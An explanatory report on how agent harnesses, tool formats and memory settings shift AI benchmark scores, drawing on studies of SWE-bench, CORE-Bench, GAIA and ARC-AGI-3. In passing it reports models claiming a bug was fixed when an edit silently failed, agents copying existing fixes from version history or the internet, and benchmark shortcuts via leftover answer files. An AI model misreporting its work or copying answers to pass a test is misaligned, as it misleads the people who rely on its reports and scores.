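| Reading the result | The model ignores or misreads the error message | The same, if the harness returns a message at all | `sed` prints nothing whether or not it changed the file |

For example, the `-E` option gives brackets and plus signs a special meaning in `sed`. If the model adds it to the command above, `sed` finds no matching line, changes nothing and reports no error. The model may then say it has fixed the bug. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* guide tells developers to always return a "failed" status and an informative message when a patch doesn't apply.

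A tool's output seems to affect scores a great deal. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 cases that altered the tool's definition, the user's request, the tool's output or the environment the tool ran in. Altering the output lowered scores the most.

Models can also fail to choose a tool that they understand. Cursor (2025), a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gave OpenAI's Codex models a tool for reading warnings about their code. Cursor had to add an instruction on when to call the tool, because the definition alone did not get the models to use it. When these models struggled with an edit, they sometimes changed the file with a short Python script instead of Cursor's editing tool.

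### How models learn a format

Early models had to learn a tool's format from a few examples in the prompt, and tools taught this way rarely raised their scores. Jacovi and his colleagues at Google found little gain in 2023, partly because their tool-free baselines were strong. In some of these baselines, the model itself wrote what the tool would have returned. Tools didn't help even on questions with difficult calculations or rare names, and some methods used up to ten times as many tokens as the model used without tools. Jacovi also warns that forcing the tool-free model to follow a procedure designed for tools gives the tools an unfair advantage.

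Now that developers train models to make tool calls, a definition is usually enough for a model to use a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* says that GPT-4.1 had more of this training than earlier models, and it advises programmers to pass definitions through a dedicated field in the request. In OpenAI's tests, this raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2% compared with pasting the definitions into the prompt and parsing the calls separately.

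This training also makes models better at some formats than others. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to use string replacement, the typed function above. Either kind of model can use either format, but it uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor, where Heule and Katz work, therefore gives each model the format it was trained on.

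Models from other developers can do very badly with OpenAI's patch format. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) tested 16 models with three editing tools. Each of the 180 tasks gave the model a file from React, a JavaScript library, with a small bug added and described in plain English. Patches failed to apply 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% of the time for GLM-4.7. The third tool, which _can1357 invented, gives each line a short tag so that the model can refer to the line without copying it. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 68.3% with this tool and 6.7% with patches.

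The bugs were so simple that the test mostly measured whether a model could make an edit. Formatting would probably account for less of the score on harder tasks, where models also fail because they can't find the right fix. The new format's advantage over string replacement was smaller, about five points for Gemini 3 Flash, and may not carry over to other programming languages.

A newer model can be worse than its predecessor at using an unfamiliar format. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, looked at failed edits in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Pi's editing tool takes a list of edits, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that doesn't exist, such as `"requireUnique": true`, and Pi rejected the call. The old and new text were correct in every rejected call that Ronacher inspected. Older Claude models did not show the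 problem.

Ronacher suspects the cause is training in Anthropic's Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for the correct ones. A model trained there would still have completed its task after a slightly wrong call, so training would have done little to correct the mistake. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its models. The failures also depended heavily on the conversation. Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's session, but he couldn't reproduce the problem from a fresh prompt. The failures disappeared when he turned on Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from writing any field outside the definition.

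Giving every model the same format may lower some models' scores more than others. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a compromise in which every model gets a shell, an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool, and can use any of them. This should work well for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but a model from another developer may not have been trained on either editing format.

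### GPT-5.4 in Codex and in a bare terminal

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports scores for the three GPT-5.4 models in two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2. Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent, while Terminus-2 gives the model a command line and no special tools. According to Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025), the developers built the original version of Terminus because commercial agents often stop to ask for a user's approval, which makes them poorly suited to scientific measurement.

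| Model, at its highest reasoning effort | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference in points | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | +4.2 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | +12.4 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | +14.7 | 52.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads its nano version by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. Someone choosing a cheap model for Codex based on Terminus-2 scores would greatly overestimate the gap between the two models. CAIS also mentions a 25% gap for the older GPT-5, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

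The Claude results did not follow this pattern. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% Anthropic reported, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as Anthropic's 51.6%. CAIS attributes the GPT gaps to the difference between Codex and a raw command line, but it doesn't explain why the Claude results differ.

The exception may not be real, because CAIS compared its Claude scores with Anthropic's published ones, which came from another test setup. It ran the GPT models in both harnesses itself. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a SWE-Bench Pro score of 55.4% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, four points above the model's Terminus-2 score. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which covers different tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 also scores higher in Claude Code (78.9%) than in Terminus-2 (74.6%).

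A shell also lets a model do much more than edit files. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted shell access could search a project's version history for the existing fix or download the repaired code from the internet, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub before recording its scores. Without these changes, giving agents a bare terminal could have raised their scores by letting them copy the fix.

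### Typed tools or batched commands?

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Terminus-2 on much longer tasks. In each of its 115 tasks, an agent has to add the features introduced in the next version of a real open-source project, which typically means changing about 3,700 lines. The main harness was OpenHands, which offers typed tools with clearly named arguments and takes one action per turn. In Terminus-2, the model has to put several commands into one structured reply.

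| Share of tasks fully solved | OpenHands | Terminus-2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 38.3% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 31.3% | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 10.4% | −7.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.3% | 20.9% | +2.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 15.7% | +0.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.9% | 10.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.2% | 16.5% | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 7.8% | −3.5 |
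| MiniMax M2.7 | 10.4% | 4.3% | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.6% | 10.4% | +0.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 5.2% | 2.6% | −2.6 |

Xu and colleagues think the typed tools helped most models by making calls easier to choose and fill in. They name GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus as the only exceptions, and suggest that these two handle batched commands better than single actions. But in their results, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B also did better in Terminus-2, by one task each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did worse there by one task.

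These differences are weak evidence about formats. The researchers ran each model once per harness, so a gap of three or four tasks could easily be chance. Even DeepSeek's gap was only nine tasks. OpenHands also differs from Terminus-2 in ways other than format, such as its built-in planning tool.

The batched format had a clearer effect on how much work the models did. Opus 4.7 averaged 59 turns per task in Terminus-2, compared with 140 in OpenHands, and wrote half as much text. A tight limit on turns would therefore favour Terminus-2, even for a model that otherwise solves almost the same number of tasks in both harnesses.

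Terminus-2's batching of commands may also have contributed to the GPT-5.4 results. Cursor reports that OpenAI's Codex models learn in training to search, read and edit files through a shell, so the GPT-5.4 models are probably familiar with a command line too. They may be less familiar with the way Terminus-2 batches commands.

### Needless calls and too many tools

A model may also call tools when it has no reason to. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needed a tool for 750 of them, and the tool returned a value different from the one the model probably remembered. The other 250 came with the same tools but could be answered without them.

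On those 250 questions, 17 of the 19 models made a needless call at most 1.61% of the time. The exceptions were two older models, Llama-3.1-70B at 77.73% and Llama-3.1-8B at 98.39%. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B, made no needless calls, so size doesn't explain the difference. Soni counts any call on these questions as a failure, even if the final answer is right, so Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0% doesn't mean all its answers were wrong. In most tests, a needless call only uses extra time and tokens, so the same habit would lower the score less.

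Skipping a necessary tool was a much more common failure for most models. Grok 4.3, the best model overall, did this on 11.8% of the relevant questions, and Qwen2.5-7B did it on 28.5%. Soni counts calls that the harness could not run as skips, so some of these models may have tried to use the tool. Soni left two other models out of the ranking because they wrote something that looked like a tool call but didn't produce a clean one that ran.

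A long list of tools can make it harder for a model to choose the right one, but the best-known evidence for removing tools is weak. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its tools were cut from 15 to 2. The example comes from Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, a 2025 post about an internal agent that answers questions about company data. Vercel tested only five questions, of which the old agent answered four and the new one answered all five. The sample code lists 17 tools for the old agent, not 15, and two for the new one.

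Besides changing the number of tools, Vercel let the new agent read the files describing the data directly, and removed much of the old prompting and the code that chose which information the model saw. The average time per question fell from 275 seconds to 77. That gain is more convincing than the extra correct answer, but it still comes from only five questions. The old agent's reported average of about 12 steps can't include its failed attempt, which alone took 100.

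Vercel says the change worked only because its data files were already well documented. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* describes a later test in which a second tool helped. An agent with both a shell and a database tool consistently reached 100% accuracy, often using the shell to check what the database returned.

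## How far does the choice of harness change comparisons between models?

Changing the harness can reverse the order of two models. In the most extreme case below, it moved the gap between two leading models by 51 points. Other careful tests found differences of a few points or none. Some of the largest effects came partly from faults in a harness or a benchmark.

### Main effects and interactions

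Suppose two models take the same test in two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Model B | 45 | 65 | +20 |

The *main effect* of the harness is its average effect across the models. Switching from harness 1 to harness 2 adds 5 points to A's score and 20 to B's, so the main effect is 12.5 points. The *interaction* between harness and model is the difference between the two gains, 15 points. This is also the change in the gap between the models, from A leading by 5 points in harness 1 to B leading by 10 in harness 2.

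A main effect distorts comparisons across harnesses but not within one, because a given harness raises every model's score by the same amount. If someone publishes A's score of 55 from harness 2 next to B's score of 45 from harness 1, A seems to lead by 10 points, a gap that exists in neither harness.

Testing both models in the same harness removes the main effect but not the interaction, because that harness may suit one model better. An interaction doesn't always reverse the order. If B's score had risen from 30 to 50, the interaction would still be 15 points, but A would lead in both harnesses.

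### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a group at Princeton University set up to compare models under the same conditions. The HAL team built a harness for CORE-Bench, called CORE-Agent, and ran many models in it.

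In late 2025, the team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, below the 51% of the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a harness that used Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 78% with that harness, as the team describes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the exact scores for four Claude models.

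| Original CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Changing the harness shifted the gap between the two Opus models by 44 points. Each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so the 9-point drop for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks. The leaderboard's entries for Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort also score no higher than 42.2%, so the model may not have worked better in CORE-Agent. The gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

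Carlini also found grading errors. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those results. If all three runs gave the same number, only that number was accepted, so right answers with tiny rounding differences were marked wrong. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. These problems affected eight tasks, and the team dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. After the corrections, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

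The rise from 42% to 95% can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the team corrected grading errors only in the second figure. But those errors can't explain the whole gap. Even if CORE-Agent had also produced valid answers on all eight tasks, it would have had 27 of 44 right, or 61%, which is still 34 points lower.

### What the repaired benchmark showed

In June 2026, members of the team published a more thorough repair in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They searched the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut was a file left over from an earlier run that already contained the answer. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39 tasks in total.

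| Repaired CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

The gap between Opus 4.5's scores in Claude Code and CORE-Agent had shrunk from 36 points to less than 8, or three tasks. Even the remaining gap may not be due to the harness, because the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code.

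Most of the change came from CORE-Agent, whose score rose from 42% to 82%. Closing shortcuts should lower scores if anything, so the rise probably came from correcting or dropping bad tasks, from easier new tasks, or from differences in how the team ran the harness. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed. The earlier gap between 42% and 78% mostly disappeared on better tasks, so it isn't a reliable measure of the harness effect.

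Other harness effects on the repaired benchmark are very large. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points in CORE-Agent but trails it by 2.5 in OpenCode, a 51-point change in the gap between the two models. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher effort setting in OpenCode, which may account for some of that change, but with the same increase in effort in Codex it solved only one more task.

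The logs partly explain GPT-5.4's low score. In one task, the links to the data files in CORE-Agent pointed to a directory that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 left them broken, looked up the paper's published results on the web and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 found similarly broken links in the same harness, replaced them and solved the task. In Codex, GPT-5.4 hit a crash caused by an overlong file path and fixed it. So the score in CORE-Agent partly measures how a model handles faults in that harness's environment.

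GPT-5.4 also worked differently in the two harnesses. It read answers off an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across all the models, answers read from charts were right 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned that code.

Opus 4.5 got the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between runs, but they still mean that a single failure in one harness is weak evidence that the model can't do a task.

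### Three harnesses on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to measure harness effects directly. He published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant that need web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each, and ran five models in three harnesses:

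- **ReAct:** the model takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** the model plays three roles, which plan the work, carry it out and review it.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a full plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The largest effect was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that hit a technical error in Anthropic's service, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The errors mostly affected the two planning harnesses, so counting them as failures is unfair to those harnesses. But excluding them may inflate their scores if the errors were more common on harder questions. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

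Whether the errors are left out or counted as failures also determines whether the ranking changes between harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 69% with ReAct and 75% with planner-actor-rater. If the errors are left out, Gemini leads Opus by 13 points with ReAct but trails it by 9 with planner-actor-rater. If they are counted as failures, Opus scores about 70% with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini leads with both harnesses.

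The way the harness organises the work accounts for only part of the 28-point gap. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The planning harnesses had identical tools, and Opus did about equally well in both. The large gap therefore appears only where the tools changed along with the harness.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, with the errors left out, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. But on the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. In a statistical test, he found an interaction between model and harness however he treated the errors, so a harness's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

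### Comparisons that found little difference

METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. It normally runs models in two general harnesses of its own, and readers had asked whether Claude Code and Codex would do better. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and picks the highest-rated one.

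To allow for chance, METR drew many random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these *bootstrap samples*, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

METR looked for problems that could have hidden an advantage. It rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. But the percentages show only which harness came out ahead, not by how much, so there could still be a moderate difference. METR's preliminary results also suggest that, of its own two harnesses, ReAct works better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Each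 commercial product was therefore compared with the general harness that seemed to suit its model better.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) found similarly small differences in scores. It tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% confidence interval for that 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points. The researchers gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which removes one way harnesses normally differ.

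Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. I doubt that the true ratio is this large. With Qwen, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn. That seems too few for a harness that has to resend the model's instructions and the conversation every turn, so Goose may be leaving some tokens out of its count. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes.

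The largest of these studies comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, in which Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. They corrected 391 of its 731 coding tasks and removed 89, then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the remaining 642. One harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a shell, while Pi and OpenCode also have tools for reading, searching and editing files.

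| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3 overtakes Kimi K3 in the Pi harness, but only by 0.6 points. Dan and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributes to the variance in whether a run succeeds. Differences between tasks account for 32%, differences between models for 2.7%, the main effect of the harness for 0.3%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.4%. These factors don't explain the other 65%.

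It's easy to read too much into the 0.3%. Suppose half of all runs use a harness in which models solve 50% of tasks and the other half use one in which they solve 60%. Few people would call that 10-point difference negligible. But each half differs from the overall average of 55% by only 0.05, and the variance of a pass-or-fail result with that average is 0.55 × 0.45. The harness's share is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 1\%.$$

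Individual passes and failures vary so much that even a large difference between averages explains little of the variance. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the scores average 94%, the harness explains 0.3% of the variance, which means that a harness's average typically lies about 1.3 points from the overall average. The model explains 2.7%, which corresponds to about 3.9 points. Measured in points, the harness therefore mattered about a third as much as the model, although its share of the variance is only a ninth as large.

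The average also hides a 7.5-point difference between Inkling's scores in Pi and OpenCode. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points. The other two models scored close to the maximum on the full benchmark, so their scores had little room to differ between harnesses.

### Would another harness give the same ranking?

A single number can express how well rankings carry over from one harness to another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, call it *inter-scaffold reliability*. It measures how closely two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the relative standing of the same models on the same tasks. For a benchmark with *n* tasks, they define it as

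$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models being good at different tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from the interaction between model and harness, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. The formula omits the main effect of the harness because it shifts all the models' scores equally. With many tasks, the terms divided by *n* become very small, and the formula approaches $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2)$. A value near 1 means that model differences outweigh the interaction, and a value near 0 means the opposite.

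Hardy and colleagues estimated this for the nine benchmarks on HAL. The lowest value was 0.151, for Online-Mind2Web, in which agents carry out tasks on live websites. There, the interaction is nearly six times as large as the lasting differences between models. The highest value was 0.852, for a benchmark where the lasting differences are nearly six times as large as the interaction. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% intervals run from 0.004 to 0.577 for the lowest value and from 0.631 to 0.947 for the highest.

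CORE-Bench, in its original form, has the highest inter-scaffold reliability despite the reversal of the two Opus models. Its leaderboard includes models that scored anywhere from 4% to 78%, so a harness can swap two models near the top and still leave almost all the weak models below the strong ones. Inter-scaffold reliability therefore depends on which models are compared, and a high value doesn't guarantee the order of two close competitors.

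Adding tasks does little to improve comparisons between models when the main problem is the interaction between model and harness. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, given the few harnesses it used. On Online-Mind2Web, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise this reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. By contrast, all nine benchmarks rank complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, with a reliability of at least 0.935. A leaderboard can therefore help someone choose a product even if it is poor evidence of which underlying model is better.

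### Why do the studies disagree?

Faulty harnesses account for some of the largest effects. The broken links in CORE-Agent made tasks harder for reasons unrelated to reproducing a paper. METR checked for similar faults in its setup and found little difference between harnesses. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of their test machines before Pi and OpenCode would install, and without the patches those harnesses might have looked much worse.

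A harness can also hide differences between models by doing the work itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and the scorer gave invented records the same marks as correct ones. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves and the scorer checked the records, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Neither change was enough by itself to reveal these differences. The same researchers also compared the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a customer-service test. Switching between them moved the same model's score by up to 0.267 on the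 same scale and changed how the models ranked.

Another possible cause is that developers train models for their own harnesses, as Cursor says they do with file-editing formats. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes models and harnesses increasingly developing together. The HAL team suggested that the Claude 4.5 models were tuned to Claude Code. GPT-5.4's high score in Codex fits this explanation, but several other results don't. Sonnet 4 is older than the 4.5 models and still gained 13 points in Claude Code. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, and METR found no advantage for either developer's harness. However, METR left out GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex best. Only a model's developer can run a proper test, which would compare the same model with and without training in the harness.

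The HAL team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. This is less convincing now that Opus 4.6, a newer model, has solved every task with CORE-Agent.

The type of task probably matters too. The studies with small differences mostly used programming and command-line work, where a model can do nearly everything through a plain shell. On a live website, the harness determines how much of each page the model sees and how it can click or type. This could explain the low reliability on Online-Mind2Web. But CORE-Bench is also command-line work, and GPT-5.4 nano's score on the original SWE-Bench Pro differed by 14.7 points between Codex and Terminus-2, so the type of task is at most part of the explanation.

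Small samples make all of these explanations hard to test. An interaction combines four scores, each with its own error. If all four are near 50% on 45 tasks, and the results are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 29 points either way. The 44-point interaction between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 is larger than that, but the 15-point interaction in the example with models A and B would take about 170 tasks to detect. Running the same tasks in every combination usually narrows the margin somewhat. With 642 tasks and scores near 95%, the margin is about 3.4 points, so a large interaction between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would very probably have shown up on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

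## Should a test let a model keep its reasoning between steps?

A model should normally keep its reasoning between steps if the score is meant to show how well it learns an unfamiliar task or how well it will work for its users. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next. It scored 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised the older history. The notes-only test partly measures how well a model decides what to write down.

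### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that the player has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a board of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The foundation, a nonprofit usually called ARC Prize, has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55 "semi-private" games for official scores and keeps 55 more for a competition.

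The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Ten people tried each game without instructions. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished a level, and a model finishes it in *a* actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that needs 40 actions where people need 20 scores 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model that can simulate a game in code can try out ideas there without lowering its score.

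ARC Prize's claim that humans "can solve 100%" of these games means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

### What is left in view at move 60?

At each move, the harness sends the model the current board. The model generates private reasoning, then a visible reply with its action and possibly a short note. The two ways of handling memory differ in what the model receives with the next board.

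Suppose a door in a game opens only while a block rests on a switch. The model discovers this at move 5 and plans the next ten moves.

| | Reasoning discarded, old messages cut | Reasoning retained, history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Move 6 | The model sees the earlier boards, actions and notes. It has to work out the plan again unless it wrote the plan down. | The model also sees the reasoning that led to the plan, and can carry on. |
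| Move 60 | The boards from the first moves have gone. The rule about the door survives only if the model kept copying it into its notes. | If the history has grown too long, a summary has replaced the older part. The rule survives if the summary includes it. |

The second column combines two features. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue.

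According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 boards fit within that limit, even with one character per cell and no other text. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

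### GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings changed

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games in July 2026. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which also cut its output tokens by a factor of about six. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the model no longer reinterpreting the game before every move. The lower token count also rules out the usual alternative explanation for the higher score, that the model did more reasoning.

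The experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI reports only a combined score. OpenAI also stands to benefit from the result, though ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% would mix the effect of the settings with the difference between the two sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a comparison with the same flaw. The 38.3% is a public-set score in OpenAI's harness, while the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 is an official score.

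Scores on the public games can't safely be converted into scores on the semi-private ones, or vice versa. ARC Prize's technical report calls the public games "materially easier", but its testing policy now describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses and published the results as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* when the model launched in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own context features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Neither harness gives the model a code interpreter. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

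| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

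The Provider Adapter was better and cheaper at every setting. It was also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level. Even so, $18,800 for 55 games is about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Reasoning effort made little difference in the Provider Adapter, where all the scores are within about three points of each other. ARC Prize normally runs each test once, so these small differences may be chance. Effort mattered a great deal in the Standard harness, possibly because the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move and a low effort setting limits the reasoning it can use to do so.

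Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with effort set to "none" as it did at "low". The 17.7-point difference is probably too large to be chance. ARC Prize doesn't explain it, but a model without private reasoning can still write its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model may have done more of its reasoning in private, which the harness discarded. The high cost of the "none" run is consistent with long visible replies, but also with longer games.

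With effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 61.5 points higher than in the Standard harness. If the model had almost no private reasoning to retain at this setting, retaining it can't explain much of the gain. Most of the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference in how the harnesses handle the conversation. Finding out which would require running the model with each feature on its own.

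TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's score of 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's score came from a better harness, so part of the gap is due to the harness rather than the newer model. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

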